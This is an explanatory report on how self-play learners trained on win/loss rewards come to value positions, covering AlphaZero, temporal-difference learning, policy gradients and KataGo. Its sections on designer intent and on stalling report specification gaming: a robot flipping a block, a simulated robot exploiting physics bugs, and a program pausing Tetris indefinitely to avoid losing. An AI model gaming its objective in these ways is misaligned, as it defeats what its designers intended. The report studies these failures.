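# Outcome-Only Rewards in Self-Play: What Learners Come to Prefer and Where They Depart from Designer Intent

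## Games, rewards and self-play

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner) tries actions, receives numerical scores for the results, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores well. In many self-play systems, the learner receives a score only at the end of the game, with one value for a win, another for a loss and usually a third for a draw. Programs trained this way have matched or surpassed the best human players in backgammon, chess and Go, and developers now use the same kind of training on language models.

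We need to explain how a learner that receives only one number per game forms preferences among thousands of positions, and what happens when the people who chose that number wanted more than it measures. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is enough to introduce the terms we need for both.

### One game, move by move

In tic-tac-toe, a state, or position, is the arrangement of marks on the nine squares. An action puts a mark in an empty square. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Before training, it might give every empty square the same probability. An episode is one game, from the empty board to the end.

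Suppose X opens in the centre and O replies in the middle of the top row. X takes the top-left corner, threatening the diagonal, and O has to block at the bottom right. X then takes the bottom-left corner, threatening both the left column and the other diagonal. O can block only one, so X wins on the next turn.

A reward is a number that the learner receives from the game, and the return is the total of the rewards over an episode. An outcome-only reward comes once, at the end, and depends only on the final result. Here X gets 0 after each of its first three moves and +1 after the fourth, while O ends with −1, so each player's return is just the result. O's mistake was its first move, because only a corner reply to a centre opening holds the draw. On each later turn O was in a losing position, meaning one from which the player to move loses against best play. But the −1 applies to the whole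 game, and the learner cannot tell from it that the first move was the mistake. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier moves deserve praise or blame for the result.

Noughts and crosses is also a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) formally define a zero-sum game as one in which the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever strategies they use. Rewards of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 each for a draw satisfy this definition.

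The zero-sum property has an odd consequence once the same policy plays both sides. Averaged over the two seats, the policy's return is always zero, however well or badly it plays, so "raise the average result" gives it no direction in which to improve. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, describe a way round this in their own system, which trains language models on games. The training procedure treats each seat in turn as the learner and holds the other seat's moves fixed, as if they were part of the environment. For that seat it tries to increase the expected return,

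J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, τ for the sequence of observations and actions from that seat, and R(τ) for the result, +1, 0 or −1. It then adds the adjustments for the two seats together. The learner gets better as X against its present self as O, and better as O against its present self as X.

Self-play is training in which the learner's opponents or partners are current or past copies of itself, but some authors use the term more loosely. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine neural networks with tree search, found that many authors claimed to use self-play on single-player problems in which no version of the policy obviously plays against another. The review suggested that the lack of a standard definition may be the reason. The term "self-play" in a paper's abstract is therefore weak evidence about how the system learned.

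### Why reward only the result

The obvious alternative in chess is to reward captures. Suppose a learner receives the queen's conventional value of nine points for capturing it, plus one point for winning the game and minus one for losing. Taking the queen and then being checkmated returns 8, while ignoring the queen and delivering checkmate returns 1, so a learner that maximises its return will take the queen and lose. Raising the value of a win to 1,000 fixes that case, but a learner in a won position would still do better by capturing the remaining pieces before giving mate, as long as the delay put the win at little risk. Rewards for sub-goals can pull play away from the goal in this way, although some carefully constructed ones leave the best policy unchanged. Rewarding only the result avoids this risk because it gives the learner no sub-goal to pursue.

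Arthur Samuel's draughts (checkers) program was one of the first to learn from games against itself. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explained that if the program could look far enough ahead, one would need to ask only whether it was still in the game. Because it could not, he substituted intermediate measures, chiefly the piece advantage. The program could adjust the other terms in its scoring formula, but Samuel fixed this one by hand, as "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". He noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" draughts, trying to lose its pieces, and further learning would make it better at that task without correcting it.

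Rewarding the result also spares the designer from having to find an expert. Conventional chess engines score a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the developers of one such engine, Stockfish, set the weights on those features by a mixture of manual and automatic tuning. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, called building human expertise into a backgammon scoring function extraordinarily difficult. He added that the expertise was unreliable, since backgammon and Othello players had abandoned many beliefs over the previous twenty years that experts once held almost unanimously. A program that imitates experts inherits their mistakes, and rewarding the result avoids this problem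 because experts agree on who won.

The rules of a game determine who has won, and a few lines of code can check for three in a row millions of times with very little computation. Li and colleagues call such a reward verifiable, but their work shows that this property depends on the code. In GameSmith, a language model writes new games but cannot change the part of the program that assigns rewards. It supplies only the functions that decide whether a move is legal, what position follows and who has won. Because a program can run without errors and still implement the wrong game, a second model writes the game again from the same description without seeing the first version. The system discards the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes.

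A learner rewarded only for the outcome gets no feedback until the game ends. When Tesauro's backgammon network began training, it moved at random, and its games often ran to several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Each game yielded only one reward. Designers can speed up learning by adding intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping, but a learner rewarded for captures, for example, may pursue them at the expense of winning.

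### From draughts to language models

Samuel's checkers program played against itself as Alpha, which revised its scoring formula during play, and Beta, which kept one formula for a whole game. It learned to play well enough to be described as "a better-than-average player". Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network, learned backgammon from the final results of games against itself, which distinguished ordinary wins from double-value wins ("gammons"). Given only the raw board, it played as well after 200,000 games as an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. A later version with hand-made features lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which used one kind of network to choose moves and another to evaluate positions,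 and learned from both human games and self-play. In March 2016 it beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in a match that *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) treats as a turning point for the field. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, and DeepMind (2017), the company behind both programs, credited its strength to no longer being limited by human knowledge. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from the rules alone, and lost none of its 100 match games against the chess program Stockfish. *SPIRAL* (2025) applied self-play to language models, which played zero-sum text games to improve their general reasoning. GameSmith provided more such games and raised a small model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 64.9, but 17 of those 19.4 points came from a first stage in which the model imitated a larger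 model's games, before it had learned from any results of its own.

### What the designer wanted

Designer intent is what the people who set the reward wanted the system to do, including what they did not write down. Someone who trains a chess program presumably wants it to win by good moves, to cope with opponents unlike itself, and perhaps not to spend eighty moves finishing a won game. A reward of +1 for winning specifies very little of that. Behaviour can differ from intent in three ways that need different fixes.

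Sometimes the reward omits something the designer cares about. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but did not require the block to be the right way up or above the blue one. The arm collected the reward by flipping the red block over so that its bottom face was on top.

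In other cases the reward would be adequate if the world were as the designer imagined it, but the learner obtains it in a way the designer did not foresee. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk. It instead exploited a bug in the simulator, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The designer had assumed, probably without noticing, that the simulated physics would rule this out. The line between these two kinds of departure is not sharp, because one could also say that the reward left out "and do not exploit the simulator". Still, the distinction is useful because flipped blocks call for another criterion in the reward, while sliding robots call for repairs to the simulator.

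Both examples are specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, in which a learner scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A chess program that wins slowly is not gaming its specification, because it has still won, though its designer may have wanted a quicker win. Surprising behavior is not a reliable sign of specification gaming either. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished professionals, but it was a good move. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell desirable novelty from undesirable novelty. The distinction depends on whether the designer would have endorsed the result.

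The remaining possibility is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the learner acquires the wrong goal. Suppose the winner of every training game of noughts and crosses happened to complete a line through the centre. "Complete a line" and "complete a line through the centre" would then have earned exactly the same returns. If the learner later played on a larger board and ignored an immediate win along the edge to skilfully build a line through the centre, it would be competently pursuing the wrong goal. Inspecting the training rewards would not have revealed this, and rewriting the reward would not help, because the problem was too little variety in the training games. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so on their broad usage this might also be a specification error. The narrower usage, which covers only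 the reward, makes it easier to locate the fault.

*Stratagem* (2026), which also trains language models by self-play, raises a related concern about win-or-loss rewards. A model may learn to win using rules specific to one game, such as "King beats Queen", instead of reasoning that carries over to other problems. This is a weaker failure than the hypothetical one on the larger board, because a model that knows only about kings and queens will be unhelpful on a mathematics problem rather than skilled at pursuing a wrong goal there.

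The words "goal", "prefer" and "avoid" can suggest more psychology than the evidence supports, so this report uses them in a narrow sense. A learner prefers one move to another if its policy gives that move a higher probability, or if it assigns a higher value to the resulting position, where value means the learner's estimate of the final result it can expect from there. It avoids a position if it gives low probability to the moves that lead there. Anyone with access to the program can read these numbers, but they can conflict. AlphaZero's network produces both move probabilities and a value, and such a network may give high probability to a move that leads to a position it rates poorly. A claim about what a learner prefers should therefore specify which number it is based on. In the simpler case of TD-Gammon, the network scored every legal move by expected outcome and the program played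 the one with the highest score, so it could "avoid" a bad position without any dread of losing. A learner's "goal" is the result that its choices tend to bring about across a range of situations.

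## How a final result becomes a judgement of every earlier position

AlphaZero starts with a neural network with random parameters. For any position s, the network outputs p, a list of probabilities for the legal moves, and v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result for the player to move. At first both outputs are meaningless. AlphaZero makes them useful through a loop of searching, playing and fitting.

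### The AlphaZero loop

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead along a small selection of the possible continuations. The search consists of many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows moves into the future. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, give the rule for choosing those moves. At each position, the simulation follows the move a with the largest value of

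Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached so far after the move, and P(s,a) is the probability the network gives the move. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and k is a constant.

Suppose k is 1 and the search has tried moves from a position 100 times. A move with an average value of 0.10, a network probability of 0.6 and 80 tries scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Another move with an average value of 0.05, a probability of 0.1 and 4 tries scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25. The search therefore tries the second move next, even though its average value is lower. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages for all the moves that led there.

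After a fixed number of simulations (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero, taking about 0.4 seconds), the search converts the counts into probabilities, π. A move that received half the tries gets a probability of one half. For the first 30 moves of a game, AlphaGo Zero sampled from these probabilities to vary its games. After that, it played the most-tried move.

When the game ends, the program scores the last position as z = −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. It then labels every position in the game with that result, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. If White won, every position with White to move gets +1 and every position with Black to move gets −1, whether Black then played a brilliant defensive move or the blunder that lost the game.

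Each position is labelled from the perspective of the player to move, so one value output can serve both sides. This is less natural when the sides have different aims. In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) trained a small version of AlphaZero on Tablut, a historical board game in which one side tries to capture a king and the other tries to bring it to a corner. They gave each side its own move and value outputs on top of a shared network.

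The last step of the loop fits the network to the stored games. Silver and colleagues adjust its parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the actual and predicted results. Suppose a position occurs in 100 games, of which the player to move wins 70 and loses 30. No single v matches every result, but the average squared error is smallest at the mean result, v = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training on wins and losses therefore produces a graded judgement of the position. In chess or Go, most positions occur only once, so the network has to estimate values from features that positions share. This also lets it evaluate positions it has never encountered.

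The term −πᵀ log p compares the network's move probabilities, p, with those from the search, π. It multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds the products and reverses the sign. For a given π, the term is smallest when p equals π. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the network gave them 0.5 each, the term would be about 0.69. If the network matched the search, the term would fall to about 0.50.

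The result z does not appear in this second term, but it affects the move probabilities indirectly by shaping the values that later searches use. AlphaZero's network therefore learns from the loser's positions as well as the winner's, because the search has usually found a better move than the network's first choice, even in a lost game.

The remaining term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squared parameters multiplied by a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It discourages large parameters, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training games. One network produces both the moves and the values. When Silver and colleagues compared this design with two separate networks, the combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results, and it raised the program's playing strength by around 600 Elo. A 200-point Elo advantage corresponds to winning about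 75% of games.

The updated network then plays the next games. More accurate values lead the search to better moves, which improves the targets for p. Better moves also improve the targets for v, because results from games between stronger players better indicate what each position is worth. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the process as a queue of games in which search makes each new game slightly better than those already in the queue, and older games drop out. AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched.

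Not every pass brings an improvement, however. Eric Jang, who built his own Go program, explained in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that searching with bad values can produce worse moves than the network's first guess. Early training therefore consists mostly of learning who wins from which positions, beginning near the end of the game, where the winner is easiest to identify. Jang also warned that programs that always resign lost games may stop generating the late positions on which the other values depend. AlphaGo Zero played 10% of its games without resignation to check that the games it resigned really were lost. Lees and Matiisen also found that using fewer than 128 simulations per move degraded both the search and the targets it produced.

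AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also differ in what v estimates. AlphaGo Zero, which assumed every game ends in a win or a loss, estimated and optimised the chance of winning. AlphaZero optimised the expected result, so a guaranteed draw and an even chance of winning or losing both have a value of 0.

### A pile of stones

A much smaller game shows the same process with exact numbers. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Let V(n) be the expected result for the player to move with n stones left. Suppose at first that both players choose at random between their legal moves.

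With one stone, the player takes it and wins, so V(1) = +1. With two stones, taking both wins, while taking one leaves the opponent with a certain win. The average of +1 and −1 gives V(2) = 0. For larger piles, each move is worth the opposite of what the resulting pile is worth to the opponent, so

V(n) = ½[−V(n−1)] + ½[−V(n−2)].

This gives V(3) = −0.5, V(4) = +0.25, V(5) = +0.125 and V(6) = −0.1875. A learner that fitted v to the results of many random games would approach these numbers without using the formula.

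A single game can give a position a misleading label. Suppose Ann starts with five stones and takes one, Bob takes two of the remaining four, and Ann takes the last two. The position with four stones is labelled −1 because Bob was to move and lost, even though he could have won by taking one stone. In random games, 62.5% of the labels for four stones are +1 and 37.5% are −1, and only their average shows that the position is favourable.

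A player can now use these averages to choose the higher-valued move. With four stones, taking one leaves the opponent on three and is worth +0.5, while taking two is worth 0. With five stones, taking two leaves three and is worth +0.5, while taking one is worth −0.25. With seven or eight, the higher-valued move leaves six. The player already follows the winning strategy of leaving the opponent on multiples of 3, although it has learned only from random games. It cannot do this from three or six stones.

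One round of improvement is not enough for larger piles. The random-play values shrink towards zero as the pile grows, and their pattern slowly drifts away from the multiples of 3. With 14 stones, the player compares V(13), about −0.0112, with V(12), about −0.0107, and mistakenly takes one stone, leaving 13 instead of 12.

Repeating the step corrects it. If both players use the improved moves and games start from every pile size, the results for one to six stones are +1, +1, −1, +1, +1 and −1, which are the exact values under best play. Four-stone positions no longer get misleading −1 labels, because the player to move no longer makes the mistake that produced them. With 14 stones, the player now compares +1 for 13 stones with −1 for 12, so it takes two and leaves its opponent with 12.

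The example has no neural network in it, and a network may be unable to represent the necessary pattern. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, in which players take any number of counters from one of several heaps and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation on the heap sizes shows who is winning, so they could check the network's value for any position. With five heaps, the value favoured the right player in about 90% of positions after 500 rounds of training. With six heaps it did so in just over 60%, and with seven in about half, no better than guessing. Incorrect early labels contributed, but Zhou and Riis attribute the failure mainly to the difficulty neural networks have with parity (whether a count is odd or even). Changing one counter can reverse the result, so the value of one position is a poor guide to the values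 of positions that look like it.

### Learning from the next position

AlphaZero waits for the end of the game to find out what an early position was worth. Temporal-difference learning, the method that gave TD-Gammon its name, instead adjusts the value of a position towards the value of the position that follows it. *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001) derives the rule by splitting the expected total reward into the reward for the next step and the value of the next position. Since the true value of the next position is unknown, the learner substitutes its current estimate. In a game where players alternate and every value is from the point of view of the player to move, the update is

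V(s) ← V(s) + α[r − V(s′) − V(s)],

where s′ is the next position, α is a small step size and r is the reward, which is 0 until the winning move. (If that move ends the game, V(s′) is 0.) Take the random-play values above, and suppose a player with four stones takes one. The opponent's position is worth −0.5, so the target for four stones is +0.5. With α = 0.1, its value rises from 0.25 to 0.275.

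Temporal-difference learning assigns credit and blame differently. In Ann and Bob's game, the whole-game label for four stones was −1. The temporal-difference target is −V(2) = 0, because Bob's move led to a position where both players are equally likely to win under random play. Ann's later play does not affect the target.

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, studied a version that considers every legal move and uses the best one as the target, whether or not the player chose it. For stones, this means replacing V(n) with the larger of −V(n−1) and −V(n−2), or with +1 if the player can win at once. Updating all the piles together, and starting from the random-play values, gives:

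| Stones left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 | −0.1875 |
| After round 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.125 |
| After round 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| After round 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| After round 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The exact values spread backwards from the end of the game. Estimates for earlier positions improve unevenly, and the estimate for four stones falls to 0 before it reaches +1. With an exact table, this procedure needs at most as many rounds as the longest game has moves. With a neural network, this bound isn't guaranteed, because the network learns from its own estimates and errors can in principle compound.

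Boige and colleagues found no such breakdown. They compared their method with their own implementation of AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Hex, a connection game they ran on a 7×7 board. Perfect solvers for both games provided the true values. Their method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. They then played the two programs against each other, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Looking only one move ahead, their program averaged −0.09 on Connect Four and +0.38 on Hex.

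The two methods probably differ in accuracy partly because they estimate slightly different quantities. Self-play results reflect games in which the players sometimes explore inferior moves, while the one-step method assumes that players always choose the best available move. In Othello and 9×9 Go, the one-step player lost to an established AlphaZero-style program that used search, but that program became stronger when its search used the one-step method's values. Boige and colleagues did not test chess or full-sized Go.

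Designers can also combine actual results with the network's own estimates. The AlphaZero variant in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) adds up the rewards over the next n steps and then uses the network's estimate of the position reached. A larger n gives more weight to what actually happened and less to the network's estimates.

### Adjusting the moves directly

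Policy-gradient methods use the result to change the move probabilities themselves, so they need neither a search nor values for individual positions. Li and colleagues, who use this approach in GameSmith, write the average adjustment over N sequences of play as

ĝ = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − bᵢ) ∇ log π(τᵢ).

Here π is the policy rather than the search probabilities. Each τᵢ is one player's side of one game, Rᵢ is that player's result, and bᵢ is a baseline, roughly the expected result. The gradient ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the change in the parameters that would most rapidly make that player's moves more probable. Training makes all of those moves more probable if the result is better than the baseline, and less probable if it is worse.

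In the stones game, a player with four stones who takes one and then plays at random against a random opponent wins 75% of the time. Taking two wins 50% of the time. Taking one is the right choice, but a quarter of the games that follow it end in defeat, and each defeat makes that choice less probable. Over many games, however, the average result is +0.5 for taking one and 0 for taking two. These averages are 0.25 above and 0.25 below the baseline of 0.25, so the policy moves towards taking one.

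A baseline can greatly reduce the noise in the adjustments without changing their average, as long as it does not depend on the moves the player chose. If the first player wins 95% of games almost regardless of what it does, then without a baseline, nearly every game reinforces whatever that player tried. With a baseline of 0.9, the first player's average result, a win counts for only +0.1 and a loss counts for −1.9. The average squared size of these multipliers falls from 1 to 0.19. The second player needs a different baseline, −0.9, and Li and colleagues point out that most games favour whoever moves first.

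The adjustment also has to use each player's own result, because in a zero-sum game one player's return is the negative of the other's. A win for X then makes X's moves more probable and O's moves less probable. Both adjustments change the same network, but they generally do not cancel because they apply to different positions. AlphaZero meets the same requirement by storing every result from the point of view of the player to move.

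The weakness of policy gradients is that they use one number to credit every move in a game. In the interview with Patel, Jang imagined 100 games of 300 moves each between two equally strong players, in which one player wins 51 games and the other 49. Suppose one win came from a better move and luck decided everything else. A learner that copies the winners then has one informative move among the 30,000 played. Millions of games can average out the noise, and a good baseline helps, but AlphaZero's search provides a separate target for every move in every game.

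### One result per game

Search gives every position in a game its own move probabilities to learn from, but the values of all those positions are learned from one shared result. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), having so few independent results can slow the learning of values and, through them, of moves.

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the same problem in designing KataGo, an open-source Go program based on AlphaZero. Each game yields only "one noisy binary result". KataGo's main training run produced about 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, so on average 57 positions shared each result and were not independent evidence about who wins. A network can memorise the outcomes of particular games instead of learning to judge positions. To prevent this, Silver and colleagues multiplied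 the value error by 0.01 when they trained a network on human games for comparison.

More games would provide more results, but computing time is limited. Searching less on each move makes games faster but weakens the search that provides the move targets. Wu compromised by searching thoroughly on a random quarter of the turns, with 600 simulations at first, and using only 100 on the rest. KataGo trained only on the thoroughly searched positions. The quick moves served to finish the game and obtain its result.

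Wu also extracted more information from each finished game. In Go, a player scores a point for every location that they occupy or surround at the end, and the second player usually gets 7.5 extra points. The winner therefore depends on the score, which depends on who owns each location. Wu trained KataGo's network to predict the score and the owner of each location as well as the winner. The network gives a probability to each possible difference in points. One part of the loss falls as the network puts more probability on the exact score, and another part penalises near misses less than distant ones.

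Wu explains the expected benefit of ownership labels in terms of credit assignment. If the network predicts that Black will own a corner, but White captures it and wins, the result alone gives a single error for the whole board, with no indication of where the mistake lies. The ownership labels produce large errors in that corner and small ones elsewhere, so the correction applies mainly to the mistaken part of the judgement. The network should then need fewer games to learn the same thing.

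Wu measured the effect in shorter training runs of about two days, each without one of KataGo's improvements, and rated the networks by playing them against each other. With the same amount of self-play computation, the full version reached 1,329 Elo and the version without ownership and score predictions reached 1,139, a difference at which the full version would win roughly three games out of four. Wu estimated that training without these predictions took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, the largest effect among the six changes tested. Without variable search depth, the program reached 1,242 Elo and training took 1.37 times as long.

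The additional predictions still helped at the end of these runs, when the program was already about as strong as a human professional. This counts against the idea that they only help a weak program recognise territory. The experiment does not show that better credit assignment caused the benefit, because additional prediction tasks can also improve how a network represents the board in general. Wu also removed the ownership and score predictions together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

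Predicting these score targets affects what the network learns about a position, but on its own it gives the program no reason to prefer a win by twenty points to a win by one. It therefore avoids the danger that comes with rewarding captures. (KataGo's search does give some weight to the score, but that is a separate design choice.) Wu suggests using the same technique whenever a result is a combination of smaller events, or closely correlated with them. Go's scoring rules break down every finished game this way, whereas a checkmate in chess is not a sum of results on individual squares.

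## Why the learner avoids losing positions, and what that avoidance means

AlphaZero has no rule that tells it to keep out of losing positions. It avoids them because it judges each move by the position that follows. As in the stones game, a move is worth the opposite of what the next position, s′, is worth to the opponent. For a player who always picks the best move, the value of the current position, s, is therefore

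V(s) = max over moves of −V(s′).

Suppose a player has three moves, leading to positions worth −0.2, +0.1 and +0.9 to the opponent. The moves are then worth +0.2, −0.1 and −0.9 to the player, who chooses the first. The third position may look harmless, perhaps because the player is a rook ahead, but the opponent has a reply that leads to a position worth −0.9 to the player. That position is so bad because of what can follow it, and so on down to a checkmate, so the program doesn't need to label any of these positions dangerous to avoid the third move.

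Game theorists call this calculation minimax, because each player minimises the best result the other can get. Under minimax, a player avoids a losing position only if another move leads to a better one. If every move is worth −1, the player has no reason to prefer one to another. A learner's estimates are imperfect, so they will usually still differ between moves, and it picks the move it rates least bad. In self-play, the same network plays both sides and steers towards positions for one side that it avoids for the other, so it has no aversion to the arrangement of pieces itself.

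In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy distinguish terminal goals (ends in themselves) from instrumental goals (means to an end) and observe that reward functions often mix the two. An outcome-only reward keeps them separate because it depends only on the result, which is the terminal goal.

AlphaZero only approximates the minimax value because its search averages evaluations. Conventional chess programs take the exact maximum and minimum at each step. Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaZero paper that this can let one badly misjudged position decide the move, whereas errors in an average tend to cancel. The average still comes close to the minimax value because the search concentrates on the best replies it finds. Suppose the opponent can answer a move with a strong reply worth +0.9 to them or a blunder worth −0.5. After ten tries split evenly,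 the average is +0.2 for the opponent, so the move looks only slightly bad for the player. After 1,000 tries, 950 of them on the strong reply, the average is +0.83.

### Which changes to the reward matter

A designer could score a loss as 0 instead of −1. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the expected reward of a move that wins with probability p changes from 2p − 1 to p, and the move with the highest p still ranks first. More generally, multiplying every result by a positive number and adding a constant (a positive affine transformation) leaves the order of preference unchanged, as *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) notes. Here the designer halves each result and adds ½, so in a game with draws, a draw's score must also change from 0 to ½.

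The best policy stays the same, but other parts of the program may need to change too. The two players' values now add up to 1, so the formula becomes V(s) = max over moves of 1 − V(s′). A program that kept the old formula would work backwards from a loss worth 0 and give every position a value of 0. The differences in value between moves are also half as large, so AlphaZero's search would spend more time on unpromising moves unless the designer halved its exploration constant. In a policy-gradient method, the average adjustment would keep its direction but be half as large.

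That equivalence fails if a player can stop or stall. Suppose an unfinished game earns 0, and compare stalling with playing on at a winning probability of p:

| Reward for win / loss | Playing on | Stalling | When stalling is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | 2p − 1 | 0 | p below ½ |
| +1 / 0 | p | 0 | never |
| 0 / −1 | p − 1 | 0 | p below 1 |

The three schemes rank finished games identically. They create different incentives to stall because an unfinished game scores 0 in all of them, while the scores for wins and losses vary. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who has a 40% chance of winning expects −0.2 from playing on and does better by never finishing. If a loss scores 0 instead, the same player expects 0.4 and plays on.

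Board games mostly close this loophole in their rules. A chess game can end in a draw when a position occurs three times or when 50 moves pass without progress. When Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero, they also stopped overlong chess and shogi games and scored them as draws. A losing player still gains by reaching a draw, but chess players regard that as good defence. Video games may need an extra rule. In two-player Atari Tennis, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, a player who does not serve within three seconds receives −1, which prevents indefinite stalling. The opponent receives nothing, so the game is no longer purely zero-sum.

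The choice of zero matters even more when rewards come at every step. Adding a constant b to each step's reward adds b times the episode's length to the return, which is harmless only if the learner cannot affect that length. In one task from *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, the learner can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave and end the episode. If every step is worth +1 and the limit is ten steps, staying returns 10 and leaving at once returns 1, so staying is better. If every step is worth −1 instead, those returns become −10 and −1, and leaving is better.

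*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the same effect in practice. A network rewarded learners according to how closely their behaviour matched an expert's. When these rewards were always positive, the learners failed the task in every environment tested, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, the learners ended them sooner but succeeded less often.

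Part of the trouble is that many programs assign a value of 0 to whatever follows the end of an episode, without anyone having chosen that value. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes treating a finished episode as if it continued in a special final state, and learning a reward for that state like any other. The paper's experiments involved neither self-play nor outcome-only rewards, but the unchosen zero has the same effect there as the zero for an unfinished game.

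This kind of explanation is easy to overextend. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes a simulated tennis player, trained against a random opponent model rather than by self-play, that won 98% of its evaluation matches mainly with blocked returns and defensive lobs. The paper attributes this "survival tennis" partly to a reward that punished lost points more than it rewarded won ones. That imbalance cannot change which shot is best on a single point that one side must win. With +1 for winning and −3 for losing, a shot that wins the point with probability p has an expected reward of 4p − 3, which is highest for the shot most likely to win. Some of the paper's other explanations are more convincing, such as that long rallies had no downside for the player and that its opponents never adapted to a repeated shot.

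### The program that paused Tetris

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes a program that stalled to escape a loss. The program plays Nintendo Entertainment System games. It starts with a short recording of a person playing, looks for values in memory that tend to rise, such as the score or the level, and treats increases in them as progress. It then tries out sequences of button presses in an emulator, which can save a game and return to it, and chooses those that seem to lead to the most progress.

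The program played Tetris very badly. Each piece it placed added a few points, so it stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused. It could press pause because the person in the recording had pressed the same button to get through the menus.

The same program paused Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames until its random sampling found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suggests that the program probably counted a paused game as modest progress because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. If that was also true in Tetris, pausing scored higher than the alternatives even though nobody had assigned a penalty to losing.

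Murphy's program paused Tetris to avoid losing, which is a good illustration of why a player might prefer an unfinished game to a lost one. The program inferred its objective from human play and chose its moves by search. Because it used neither self-play nor outcome-only rewards, the pause is not evidence about either. AlphaZero could not have paused a chess game in this way, since each of the 4,672 moves its policy can represent in chess is a way of moving a piece.

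### Does the learner seek reward?

Whether a program like AlphaZero avoids losing because it wants reward depends partly on what "goal" means. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers use the word both for maximising return and for concrete accomplishments, such as grasping a spoon. A learner could have a goal in one sense without having the same goal in the other.

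The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for this to hold, without affirming or refuting the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the hypothesis excludes goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. For example, no single reward would capture the goals of a designer who wanted a chess program to win and to play beautifully, but did not accept that any amount of beauty could be weighed against a win. This problem does not arise for a designer who cares only about the result.

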